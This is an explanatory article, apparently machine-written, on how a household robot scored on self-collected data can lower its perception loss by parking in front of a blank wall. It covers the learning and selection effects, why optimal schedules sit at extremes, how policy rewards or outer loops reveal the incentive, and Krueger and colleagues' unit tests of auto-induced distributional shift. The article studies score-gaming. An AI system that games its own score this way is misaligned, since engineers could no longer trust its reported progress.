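# Perception losses scored on self-collected data and the incentive to seek easy observations

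## A robot that learns to see from the data it gathers

Robot perception learning is the study of how a robot learns to interpret its cameras and other sensors when its own movements determine what they pick up. In one form, the robot collects its own training data during training. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) call this closed-loop data collection in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, and recommend it partly because large ready-made datasets may never exist for every robot, sensor and task. A side effect is that engineers judge the perception model by its average error on observations the robot chose.

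A household robot might have a camera in its head and a model that predicts the camera's next frame. The model does badly in the kitchen because people walk through, steam rises, and a cupboard door opens on a shelf that no earlier frame showed. If the robot then parks in front of a blank wall in the hallway, every frame looks like the one before, the predictions are nearly perfect, and the average error drops. If the error is 0.020 per frame in the kitchen and 0.001 at the wall, a robot that splits its day evenly between the two has an average error of 0.0105, about half the kitchen figure, even if its model has not changed.

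*Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (Bliek, 2013) shows the same behaviour in a small simulation. A simulated camera of 32 × 32 pixels moved over a greyscale picture of 512 × 512 pixels. At each step it could move one pixel in any of four directions or stand still, and a small neural network predicted the pixels it would see next. Bliek compared four rules for choosing the movement. One repeated whichever recent command had given the smallest error, with a one-in-five chance of a random command instead. Over 5,000 steps, the camera using this rule mostly stood still, and it finished with the lowest error of the four. Bliek scored each network on the pixels its own camera visited, so this camera scored best despite having hardly looked at the picture. Bliek wrote the error-minimising rule by hand, so the simulation does not show whether a learning system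 would arrive at such a rule unaided.

### Once round the loop

Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, write out the whole cycle as an algorithm for simulated robot arms. Carried over to the household robot, it runs like this:

1. Act. The *policy*, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, takes in the current frame and returns a command, such as "drive forward 20 centimetres".
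2. Observe. The camera delivers the next frame.
3. Store. The frame and the command go into the *replay buffer*, the store of past observations.
4. Update. The training program draws a batch of frames from the buffer and adjusts the model so that its error on them falls. It may adjust the policy as well.
5. Act again, with the changed model.

In the main experiment of Zarifis and colleagues, ten copies of the simulation run side by side for 400 steps each, which gives 4,000 new observations per cycle. The buffer holds 200,000 frames.

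A designer can choose the camera, the network, the error formula, the buffer size, how often the model updates and what earns the policy a reward, but the robot's policy controls which frames arrive. Those frames fill the buffer that supplies the training batches, and the average error is calculated over them too. If the household robot takes ten frames a second and keeps the latest 200,000, the buffer covers about five and a half hours, so one night facing the wall fills it with images of the wall. The frames also affect the policy through the visual model. In the system of Zarifis and colleagues, the policy receives the model's compressed encoding of each frame and never the raw picture, so every update to the model also changes the policy's input and, with it, where the arm moves next.

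A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often each observation occurs when the robot follows that policy. A household robot that stays near its charging dock might see the hallway wall in 70% of its frames, while one that follows people around would mostly see the kitchen.

Self-collected data can lean towards dull observations even when nothing rewards the robot for collecting them. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a real robot arm play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours. One AI model looked at the scene and proposed tasks, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a second model tried to do them. This was meant to produce varied data, but most of the transitions were very similar. Yin and colleagues warn that ordinary training on such data easily overfits to the simple patterns and misses the rare interactions.

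A designer could remove the choice by sending the robot round the flat on a preset route. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that control their own observations, does not count such a route as active perception, however many different views it yields. Its definition requires the system to select an action partly for its expected effect on what it will see next, and in the service of a task. A robot that parks at a wall because walls are predictable meets the first condition but not the second, since it has no task.

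### What the numbers measure

A *perception loss* is a number that measures how badly a perception model reconstructs, predicts or labels an observation; lower is better. Bliek's is typical for prediction:

e = (1/p) · ‖P(s, m) − s′‖²

Here s is the current frame, m the movement command, P(s, m) the frame the network predicts, s′ the frame that arrives and p the number of pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and real frames, taken over all pixels. If the household robot's model predicts a closed cupboard and the door swings open, most of the loss comes from the pixels of the door and the shelf behind it.

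A model of the form P(s, m), called a *world model*, predicts the next observation, or an encoding of it, from the current one and the action. Given the hallway and the command "turn left", a good world model predicts that the coat rack will slide to the right. Training it requires no human labels because the camera records the correct outcome a fraction of a second later. This is *self-supervised learning*, in which the data themselves contain the target.

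The robot's *self-collected loss* is its average perception loss over the observations it chose to gather, here the kitchen and the wall in whatever proportion it visited them. Its *held-out loss* is the average over observations it neither chose nor trained on, such as a thousand short clips that an engineer films in every room of the flat. Zarifis and colleagues use held-out loss to score their models, on 3,000 images that they rendered once from random arm positions and reused for every method. Held-out tests have their own problems, which need separate treatment.

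An observation's *irreducible error* is the loss that remains however long the model trains. The household robot can watch the tree outside the kitchen window for a year and still fail to predict how each leaf will move, an example that *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) uses for the same purpose. A high loss can therefore come from the tree as well as from the model, and the robot could lower its average loss by turning away from the window.

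Finally, an *intrinsic reward* is one that the program computes from the agent's own models, with no outside task involved. If the household robot's reward rises as its prediction error falls, it gets the most reward by looking at the wall. Reversing the sign makes the wall the least rewarding view. Zarifis and colleagues use the reversed sign, so their robot arms seek out frames that the model reconstructs or predicts badly.

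### The same model on a fixed dataset

Most machine learning gives a model no way to seek easy observations, because the data are collected before training. *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (2016) trained a video predictor on recordings of robots pushing objects, held out 5% of the training recordings for validation, and also tested the predictor on objects it had not seen. Its predictions had no effect on which recordings were in the test. A network trained this way can still score well on its training images by memorising them, but testing it on the held-out recordings will reveal this.

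Sun and colleagues add that a robot's data violates a standard assumption of learning theory, that samples are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Shuffling a collection of photographs can come close to meeting this assumption, but a robot's frames arrive in sequence. The robot's current position limits what it can see a second later, so neighbouring frames resemble each other, and the mix of frames shifts whenever the policy changes. The researchers argue that collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem.

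*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) shows how much the choice of data can matter. A world model trained on 3,000 expert demonstrations and 500 actively collected episodes matched one trained on 300,000 demonstrations in how faithfully the predicted robot hand followed its commands. The gain came from a robot that gathered data well, but the freedom to choose its data also allows a robot to gather data badly.

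The household robot is somewhat ahead of current practice. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*, companies in 2026 still pay people to wear cameras, steer robots by hand or do chores in sensor gloves, and robots that produce training data while doing useful work are still a goal. 1X (2026), which makes a home robot called NEO, trained its world model on web video, 900 hours of first-person human video and only 70 hours of robot data. But the company says it wants exploration, evaluation and refinement all to run on NEO's own experience. Evaluation is the worrying part of that plan, because the score would be computed from observations the robot chose itself.

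### Why the robot has little else to go by

The robot cannot simply be given a better measure of success, because in the setting that Bliek describes, it has only its sensor readings and motor commands, and nobody tells it what is good or bad. No label identifies the object on the counter as a colander. The robot must compute any measure of its own success from those readings, and the obvious candidate is the gap between what it predicted and what it observed. Other measures, such as how fast that gap is closing or how uncertain the model is about a view, come from the same model and the same frames.

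Bliek sets the agent the goal of "understanding" its environment but concedes that this has no clear definition, which is a deeper problem than the missing labels. The substitute goal is to correctly predict the next sensor values over as much of the reachable space as possible, which requires both accuracy and breadth. Accuracy is easy to compute, but Bliek found no clear metric for breadth and judged it from plots of the camera's path. An average over self-collected frames therefore measures accuracy but not breadth, which is why the motionless camera scored well.

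A designer who tries to restore breadth by requiring good prediction everywhere must decide how much each view counts. Weighting every position and angle the robot can reach equally would make the test largely walls, floor and ceiling. Any other weighting reflects a judgment about what the robot needs to see, which nearly amounts to specifying its task. For example, a cleaning robot has to find table legs but can ignore the label on a spice jar, which a cooking robot has to read. Li and colleagues find the same dependence on the task across the field. Researchers value surface coverage in 3D reconstruction, keeping the target in view in tracking, and successful grasps in manipulation.

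The reported improvement depends on which pixels are scored. When Zarifis and colleagues compared two exploration rewards in a scene with objects, the better one lowered the error by 5.6% over the whole image, but by 24.3% on pixels showing the robot and 17.0% on pixels showing objects. Background fills so much of each image that it can dominate the overall figure. The most relevant measure of improvement in perception depends on what the arm is for.

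### Three ways for an observation to be easy

An *easy observation* is one on which the current model has a low loss. A blank wall is easy because it has little content. A model that has learned almost nothing can predict it accurately by guessing a uniform grey, even after the robot rolls a little to the left.

If a robot stands still in front of a crowded bookshelf and nobody takes a book, it can predict the next frame by copying the last one. The 2016 study of robot pushing included this method as a baseline that any real predictor should beat, but on a static scene no model can beat it by much. The same shelf is harder for a model that has to compress and reconstruct the image, because it must still represent every spine.

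The kitchen as seen from the charging dock has content and movement, but the model has seen this view thousands of times, including the way the cupboard door swings. This long exposure has made the observation easy. The low loss reflects real learning, but that learning may not carry over to other places. Alper Canberk of the company Sunday Robotics, in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, says that many home robots look capable in places they have seen before and struggle in a new home with a different layout. He says the difference is "whether the model is learning transferable structure or simply exploiting familiarity".

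These causes can overlap in a single frame, but one can often tell them apart by changing the robot's motion or location. When the robot starts moving, the bookshelf becomes hard to predict, while the wall stays easy. If the robot is moved to another flat, the new walls are as easy to predict as the old ones, but the new kitchen is harder than the old one. One can also score easy and hard data separately, since a single average would mix the two. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018) reported its world model's loss separately for "easy" data, in which only the agent itself moved through an empty room, and for "hard" data with objects present.

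Familiarity is the difficult case, because successful learning makes things familiar. If the household robot's average error falls over a month, its model may have learned how the kitchen behaves, or the robot may have spent more of its time in the hallway, where observations are easier to predict. Both may also be true. The average can't distinguish these explanations, so a falling loss alone doesn't show that the robot sees better.

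## How the choice of views lowers the loss without any learning

An engineer can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of easier frames by keeping the robot's old frames. Last month's frames have not changed, so if this month's model has a lower loss on them than last month's model did, the model has improved on those frames. Any remaining drop in the average loss comes from the frames the robot has gathered since.

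Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓ(θ, x) for its loss on an observation x, and d(x) for the share of the robot's frames that show x. The self-collected loss is then

L(θ, d) = Σ d(x) · ℓ(θ, x),

summed over all observations. Suppose the model changes from θ to θ′ while the visitation distribution changes from d to d′. Then

L(θ′, d′) − L(θ, d) = [L(θ′, d) − L(θ, d)] + [L(θ′, d′) − L(θ′, d)].

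The first bracket is the *learning effect*, which compares the new model with the old one on the old data. The second is the *selection effect*, which compares the new data with the old data under the new model. The split is exact because L(θ′, d) is added once and subtracted once.

In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the same identity, which they call a tautology, to predictions that change what people do. They call its two parts learning and steering. In their setting the deployed model determines the data, whereas an engineer can change a robot's policy without changing its perception model. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) allows for this separation by giving the loss one argument for the model that shapes the data and another for the model that is scored. Holding the first argument fixed recovers ordinary machine learning.

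A learner can appear to improve by steering which data it receives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender that can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a learner's input distribution caused by the learner's own outputs or actions. The selection effect is the amount by which such a shift changes the loss.

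### Four places in a flat

Suppose the household robot can look at four places, with these invented losses:

| Place | Current loss | Irreducible error | Equal visits | Wall-seeker's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25% | 94% |
| Corridor | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% | 2% |
| Kitchen | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% | 2% |
| Window on a busy street | 1.00 | 0.70 | 25% | 2% |

A robot that divides its time equally among the four views has an average loss of (0.02 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.455. If it keeps to that schedule and learns everything it can, each loss falls to its irreducible error and the average falls to 0.2275. A second robot learns nothing but spends 94% of its time at the wall and 2% at each of the other views. Its average loss is 0.94 × 0.02 + 0.02 × (0.20 + 0.60 + 1.00) = 0.0548. This is about a quarter of the first robot's loss after learning, even though the second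 robot's loss over equal visits is still 0.455.

The second robot can match the 0.2275 loss of perfect learning by spending 64% of its time at the wall, rather than 94%, and splitting the rest equally between the other places.

A robot that does both, starting from equal visits and ending as a perfect learner with the wall-seeker's schedule, lowers its loss from 0.455 to 0.0274. Comparing the two models on the old data gives a learning effect of −0.2275 and a selection effect of −0.2001. Comparing them on the new data gives −0.0274 for learning and −0.4002 for selection. Both pairs add up to the same total, but the old data give the more useful figure for learning here because they cover the whole flat. If the robot had spent last month at the wall, last month's frames would be a poor test of how well it now sees the kitchen.

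The selection effect can also be positive. Suppose the robot's loss in the kitchen falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the robot also starts spending 70% of its time there and 10% in each other place. Its self-collected loss rises from 0.455 to 0.472. The learning effect is −0.025, but the extra time in a difficult room raises the loss by more than that.

Place names are a crude way to track this. If the robot starts visiting the kitchen only at night, when nobody is cooking, the kitchen's share of the frames stays the same while its loss falls. In a log by room, the model would appear to have improved. The robot might also cause people to stop and stare at it, so a given frame leads to an easier next frame than before. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates these two kinds of change for a fixed model. In its example, a model trained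 to predict employment from West Virginia census data is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower because Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already predicted poorly, or because similar people have jobs at different rates.

For the robot, both changes belong to the selection effect, since neither alters the model. Telling them apart requires overlapping data because, as Cai and colleagues explain, one can only compare outcomes for inputs that are common in both datasets. Once the robot stops looking out of the window, it collects no new frames that could show whether the street has become easier to predict.

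### Why the lowest loss is at an extreme

Each further one per cent of its time that the wall-seeker moves from the kitchen to the wall lowers its average loss by the same amount, 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.0058. The schedule with the lowest loss therefore contains no kitchen time unless something forces the robot to go there.

This holds because, for a fixed model, the average loss is linear in d. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove in general that the expected loss of a fixed decision under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its two expected losses. A linear function on a shape with flat sides has a minimum at a corner. If the robot can divide its time freely, its possible schedules form a tetrahedron, and each corner is a schedule that spends all the time in one place. The wall corner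 has the lowest loss, 0.02. If cleaning duties keep the robot in each place for at least 2% of the time, the schedules form a smaller tetrahedron, and the wall-seeker's 94% schedule is its wall corner.

A real robot has to drive through the corridor to get from the kitchen to the wall, so it cannot reach every schedule. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe what it can reach. Each policy π has an *occupancy measure*, which counts how often the robot takes action a in state s:

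η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Here t counts time steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. With finitely many states and actions, the reachable measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. It is the smallest one containing the measures of all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that each deterministic policy corresponds to a corner. Minimising a fixed loss over this set is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same two-step method, which first finds the best reachable measure and then a policy that produces it.

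Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, reaches the corridor after one step and the wall after two, and then stays at the wall. With γ = 0.9 and the measure normalized to sum to one, the kitchen gets 10% of the weight, the corridor 9% and the wall 81%. The loss is 0.094, compared with 0.60 if the robot stays in the kitchen.

"Extreme" here describes a schedule's position in the set of reachable schedules, so an extreme schedule can still include a variety of views. If the building's layout requires every policy to pass through all four rooms, the best policy does too. A robot with two equally easy walls can also divide its time between them without raising its loss.

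So far the model has stayed fixed. If it adapts fully to whatever the robot collects, the relevant quantity is

L*(d) = min over θ of L(θ, d).

For each model, the loss changes linearly as one schedule is mixed into another. L* is the lowest of these straight lines at each point, so it can only bend downwards, which makes it concave. If two schedules are mixed half and half, one model must serve both, whereas two separate models could each do at least as well on their own half. The mixture's loss is therefore at least the average of the two separate losses, so one of the original schedules is at least as good as the mixture. Repeating this argument leads back to a corner.

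The bend appears in a very small model that can give only one number as its guess for the brightness of the next view, which is 1 in a lit room and 0 in a dark one. If the robot spends a share p of its time in the lit room, the best guess is p and the mean squared error is p(1 − p). The error is zero if the robot always stays in one room and 0.25 if it splits its time equally. At p = 0.6 the error is 0.24. Spending more time in the lit room lowers it immediately, while spending more time in the dark room raises it to 0.25 before lowering it. Small improvements would therefore lead the robot to spend all its time in the room it already visits more. In the four-place example, a perfect model can recognise each place and reach the irreducible error in all four at once, so L* is linear again.

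Retraining would not expose the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces. An engineer can check this by collecting fresh data, fitting the best possible model to them and comparing it with the deployed model. If the robot is parked at the wall, a model fitted to the wall passes this check, even if it is useless in the kitchen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never give a reason to change the model.

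### When the model has to predict the visits

The cost of mixing is easiest to calculate for the *log loss*. Before each observation arrives, the model gives every possible observation x a probability q(x). Its loss is −ln q(x) for the one that occurs, so a confident correct forecast costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Suppose the model has no other information and only has to forecast which of the four places comes next. Its best forecast is to set q equal to d, the robot's actual visit shares. The average loss is then

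H(d) = −Σ d(x) · ln d(x),

which is the Shannon entropy of the visits, a measure of how spread out they are. For equal visits it is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. For the wall-seeker it is about 0.29 nats, of which the wall accounts for 0.06 and the three rare places for 0.23. A robot that never leaves the wall has an entropy of zero.

A robot that spends 94% of its time at the busy window and 2% in each other place also scores 0.29, because the model has to name the place, not draw the traffic. The lower loss comes from repeating one view, so the wall has no advantage under this loss. Grünwald and Dawid give corresponding formulas for other losses, such as the *zero-one loss*, which is the share of wrong guesses, and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

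| Best achievable loss | Formula | Equal visits | Wall-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ d ln d | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ d² | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest d | 0.75 | 0.06 |

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses the log-loss relation while the model is still learning. The log loss is then an upper bound on the entropy of the visited states, and equals it once the model is accurate. *SMiRL* rewards its agents for reducing the log loss, whereas some exploration methods do the opposite and maximise entropy.

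The identity changes when the model receives an input. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives the best log loss in that case as the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Suppose the robot always drives from the wall to the corridor, the kitchen, the window and back to the wall, with one observation at each stop. It visits the four places equally often, so the entropy of its visits is 1.39 nats, yet a model given the current place can predict the next one without error. A robot with a world model can therefore have a low log loss on a varied route, provided the route is regular and the model only has to predict places. If the model has to predict every pixel of the street, the loss at the window is high again.

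### Which perception losses a robot can lower this way

A robot can lower a perception loss by choosing its views only if the loss differs between observations it can reach and its actions affect how often those observations occur. Krueger and colleagues state the first condition for their recommender, where an incentive to drive users away is present if some types of user are easier to predict than others. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the score, whether or not a learner would discover it.

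The second condition requires that two reachable visitation distributions have different average losses. A robot following the worse one can then improve its score without learning. It is not enough for the robot's actions to affect what it sees at any moment. For example, a robot that can choose the order of its rounds but must spend a quarter of each day in each place reports a loss of 0.455 in every order if its model is fixed.

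The robot can't lower its loss by choosing views if the dataset or route is fixed, or if every reachable observation has the same loss. Nor can it do so if it already follows the schedule with the lowest loss. Once it is parked at the wall, it can only go from 0.02 to 0.01 by learning. If an engineer always counts each of the four places as a quarter of the score, however often the robot visits it, the robot gains nothing by changing how often it visits each one. It could still choose easier moments within each place, and the engineer would still need some frames from all four.

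The robot will not necessarily choose the wall, however. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) discuss the objection that an agent minimising surprise should shut itself in a dark room. They reply that surprise depends on the agent's model, and that a dark room without food would be very surprising under a model that assigns food a high probability. Suppose the robot has a fixed model that assigns a probability of 70% to the kitchen, 15% to the corridor, 10% to the window and 5% to the wall. Its log loss is 0.36 in the kitchen and 3.00 at the wall, so it would get the lowest average loss by never leaving the kitchen. The easiest view therefore depends on the model, but an agent that minimises average loss would still look only at that view.

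The objective that Schwartenbeck and colleagues propose does avoid the extreme, because it is not an average of losses. Their agent minimises the *relative entropy* between the outcomes it is likely to reach and those it prefers,

KL(d, q) = Σ d(x) · ln [d(x) / q(x)].

This equals the average log loss minus the entropy of d, so for the same average log loss, a more varied d gives a lower value. The expression is convex in d and smallest when d equals q. With the expectations above, the robot would spend 70% of its time in the kitchen, 15% in the corridor, 10% at the window and 5% at the wall. The corner argument applies to scores that average a loss over the robot's observations, but not automatically to a training objective with an extra term for variety.

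How hard it is to lower the loss this way depends on the environment. Berseth and colleagues note that an agent in a static environment may find a low-entropy policy trivially. In an unstable one, where disruptive events happen whatever the agent does, it needs skill to keep its observations predictable. A robot in a quiet flat only has to stop in front of a wall, but one in a home with small children may have to work out which door to close.

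### After perfect learning

In the four-place example, the robot still has an incentive to avoid the kitchen after perfect learning. Perfect learning halves the loss on each schedule, to 0.2275 for equal visits and 0.0274 for the wall-seeker's schedule. Switching from equal visits to the wall-seeker's schedule then lowers the loss by 0.2001 instead of 0.4002, but it still divides the loss by about eight, as it did before any learning.

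Learning changes how much avoiding each place lowers the loss. Before learning, moving one per cent of the time from the kitchen to the wall lowers the loss by 0.0058, and moving the same time from the window to the wall lowers it by 0.0098. After learning, the reductions are 0.0014 and 0.0069. The kitchen figure falls more because the model can learn how cupboard doors swing, but not which stranger will walk past the window next.

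The incentive to seek easy observations would vanish after perfect learning if every reachable observation had the same irreducible error. A simulator with no randomness comes close to meeting this condition if the model is large enough to reproduce it exactly. In a real home, cameras add noise and people are unpredictable, and a model of limited size will do better on some scenes than others however long it trains.

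A designer could instead score the *excess loss*, which is the current loss minus the irreducible error. A perfect learner's excess loss is zero everywhere, so the wall would have no advantage. The learner in the example is not yet perfect, and its excess losses are 0.01 at the wall, 0.15 in the corridor, 0.45 in the kitchen and 0.30 at the window, so the wall would still give the best score. The designer would also have to know the irreducible errors, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* warns that estimating what a model could still learn is itself a non-trivial problem.

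## When a learning system acts on the incentive

The household robot would get a lower average loss by parking at the wall, but it will only learn to park there if something in its training or planning connects the loss to its movements. The most common set-up has no such connection, because the training program fits the model to frames already in the buffer, and changing the model can't replace them with easier ones.

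### The missing term

Let φ stand for the policy's parameters. The visit shares d(x) depend on φ, so the self-collected loss becomes

L(θ, φ) = Σ d(x; φ) · ℓ(θ, x),

and it has two derivatives:

∂L/∂θ = Σ d(x; φ) · ∂ℓ(θ, x)/∂θ

∂L/∂φ = Σ ∂d(x; φ)/∂φ · ℓ(θ, x).

Ordinary gradient descent on the model uses only the first, which improves the model on the frames that arrived, weighted by how often each kind arrived. The second, which the training program never computes, gives the direction in which the policy would have to change to bring in easier frames.

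Suppose the robot spends a share p = 1/(1 + e^−φ) of its time at the wall, where its loss is 0.02, and the rest in the kitchen, where its loss is 0.60. At φ = 0 it divides its time equally and has an average loss of 0.31. The missing derivative of the average loss with respect to φ is p(1 − p) · (0.02 − 0.60) = −0.145, so raising φ lowers the loss. One gradient step of size 1 would increase the share of time at the wall to about 54% and cut the average loss to 0.289, with no change to the model.

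A program can estimate this derivative without a map of the flat, because

∂L/∂φ = Σ d(x; φ) · ℓ(θ, x) · ∂ ln d(x; φ)/∂φ,

which is an average over frames the robot has already collected. In the example, the last factor is 0.5 for a wall frame and −0.5 for a kitchen frame, and the average comes to −0.145 again. For a robot that moves step by step, the usual version multiplies the derivative of each action's log-probability by the losses that follow the action. This is the *REINFORCE* method, a standard way of training a policy from rewards.

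When the policy acts on the model's encoding of each frame, as in the robot arms of Zarifis and colleagues, the same parameters θ can also affect both the model's accuracy and the data it is scored on. The full derivative of the loss with respect to θ then contains one term for accuracy and one for the shift in the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) write out both terms in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* and point out that ordinary retraining follows only the first.

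Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes this kind of training as having a *stop-gradient* in front of the data. A stop-gradient is a programming operation that passes a number along unchanged but treats its derivative as zero. The robot's engineers don't have to insert one, because the program that computes the derivatives doesn't include the flat or the people in it.

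*Predictors as Agents*, a blog post, originally argued that a trained predictor would drift towards outcomes that are easy to predict, but its author later retracted the argument. In the retraction's example, a model can make either of two self-fulfilling predictions, A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. Training rewards the model for matching those frequencies, so it stays near 70/30 or drifts further towards A, even if B is easier to predict. Over time it gets better at describing both outcomes, but it doesn't produce B more often.

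A stop-gradient does not keep the data fixed, however. An update to the model may still send the robot to the hallway by accident, and the new frames may happen to be easier, but there is no systematic pressure toward easier frames.

### How the loss can reach the actions

A learning system acts on the incentive most directly when its policy is rewarded for low loss. If the reward for each frame is −ℓ(θ, x), reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase its reward, estimates the missing term from experience. Some researchers build agents this way on purpose. Treutlein and Hudson note that *Q-learning* has the same effect in their setting, where a forecaster's forecasts influence the outcome. Q-learning estimates the score that follows each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate includes the action's effect on the outcome, which a stop-gradient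 would leave out.

A designer might instead train the controller and the model on one shared error. With Bliek's prediction loss, the derivative can pass through the movement command m into the controller. This derivative treats the next frame s′ as fixed, so the term for how the command changes that frame is still missing. Suppose the robot turns 10 degrees and the model predicts the view after an 8-degree turn. The derivative pushes the controller towards a larger command, because that would have brought the prediction closer to the frame that arrived. It doesn't show which command would have led to an easier frame. If the robot trains in a simulator that can also compute how s′ depends on m, plain gradient descent on the shared error can steer the robot towards the wall.

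A system that plans can act on the incentive even if its policy is never trained. Its planner uses the world model to predict the results of several action sequences and chooses the one with the best score. Designers have a good reason to subtract a penalty for expected model error from that score, since a plan that relies on wrong predictions is likely to fail. For example, fetching a cup from the kitchen might be worth 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.60 for the trip and 0.02 for staying at the wall. If the penalty is λ times the expected loss, the robot stays at the wall once λ · (0.60 − 0.02) exceeds 0.5, which means a λ above about 0.86. The planner needs only a rough estimate of the model's error, such as the disagreement between several copies of the model.

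The easiest route to miss is an *outer loop*, a process that compares several learners and keeps the best. It might choose among robots, saved versions of a model (*checkpoints*) or rules for collecting data. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that scores each setting by its accumulated loss. Such a search favours settings that lead a learner to influence its data, even if every learner has a stop-gradient.

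Engineers can act as the outer loop. Suppose a team tests two collection policies with identical models, and the first robot spends 40% of its time at the wall while the second spends 70% there. With the losses above, their average losses are 0.368 and 0.194. The team keeps the second policy, tries variations on it, and again keeps the one with the lowest loss. After several rounds the robot faces the wall most of the day, although nobody asked for that and no program computed a derivative with respect to φ. Holding out a random tenth of each robot's frames for validation would not help, because that tenth contains the same proportion of wall.

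### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being *present* and a learner acting on it. They call the incentive *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the incentivised behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

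Ordinary training of the perception model hides the household robot's incentive to park. Rewarding the policy for low loss reveals the incentive, but the robot may still not act on it, perhaps because it has never found the hallway or because a cleaning reward outweighs the gain. An engineer who sees a robot roaming the flat therefore can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the robot hasn't learned to exploit it yet.

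Shifts that a learner causes in its own data are not always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm. If it works well, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, which is the purpose of the alarm. A robot that learns to keep its lens out of the steam also gets easier frames, and few people would object. The concern is that a learner will improve its score by a means its designers did not intend, especially after a change to the training that seemed unrelated to the goal. Krueger and colleagues note that practitioners often hide such incentives by training offline, and warn that this protection is brittle if nobody knows what provides it.

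### A test with two targets

To find out which training methods reveal the incentive, Krueger and colleagues designed very small problems that they call *unit tests*, a term from software engineering for a check on one component. The problems are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. The supervised test works as follows:

1. The learner has no inputs. It outputs two numbers, its predictions for a "noisy" target and a "trigger" target (labels added here for clarity).
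2. The environment draws the trigger target from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It draws the noisy target from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² if a hidden switch is on, and sets it to exactly 0 if the switch is off.
3. The learner's loss is its squared error on the two targets.
4. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the trigger target, the switch is off at the next step. Otherwise it is on.

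Both targets have mean 0, so the most accurate prediction at any single step is 0 for both. With σ² = 1, an honest learner has an expected summed squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the trigger target has an expected error of about 1 + 0.25 on that target. Once the switch is off, its error on the other target is 0, so its total is about 1.25.

The manipulating learner has a higher summed error on the first step, 2.25, because the switch is still on. Over two steps its total is 3.5, compared with 4 for the honest learner. Over a long run, manipulation gives a lower total error whenever σ² is more than 0.25.

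Gradient descent does not find this trade. If the current trigger prediction is 0.6, the expected derivative of the squared error is 2 · 0.6 = 1.2, so the update moves the prediction back towards 0. The switch does not affect this derivative, because it changes the size of a later error on the other target, which the derivative at the current step does not include.

Krueger and colleagues compared plain training with *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, the loop ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the supervised test, it ranked learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. Random targets push some learners' trigger predictions above 0.5, and those learners then tend to have lower losses. The outer loop therefore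 copies them before gradient descent has pulled their predictions back.

The plain learners passed, almost never showing the manipulating behaviour. With population-based training, large populations often failed, especially when the intervals were short. Krueger and colleagues plot the trigger prediction for the supervised results but don't give a failure rate. The experiment shows that an outer loop can reveal the incentive, but it is little help in estimating how often this would happen in a larger system.

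In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move at each step. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current reward, so defecting was the intended behaviour. REINFORCE on its own learned to defect, but adding population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 or 1,000, could produce persistent cooperation.

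Cooperation appeared even when T was 1, although one would expect the outer loop to need a long interval for an agent to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago as well, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same could happen to an engineer who compares robots on a single frame each. A robot whose policy makes it stand still was probably standing still a moment earlier, so the frame is easy to predict and the policy scores well.

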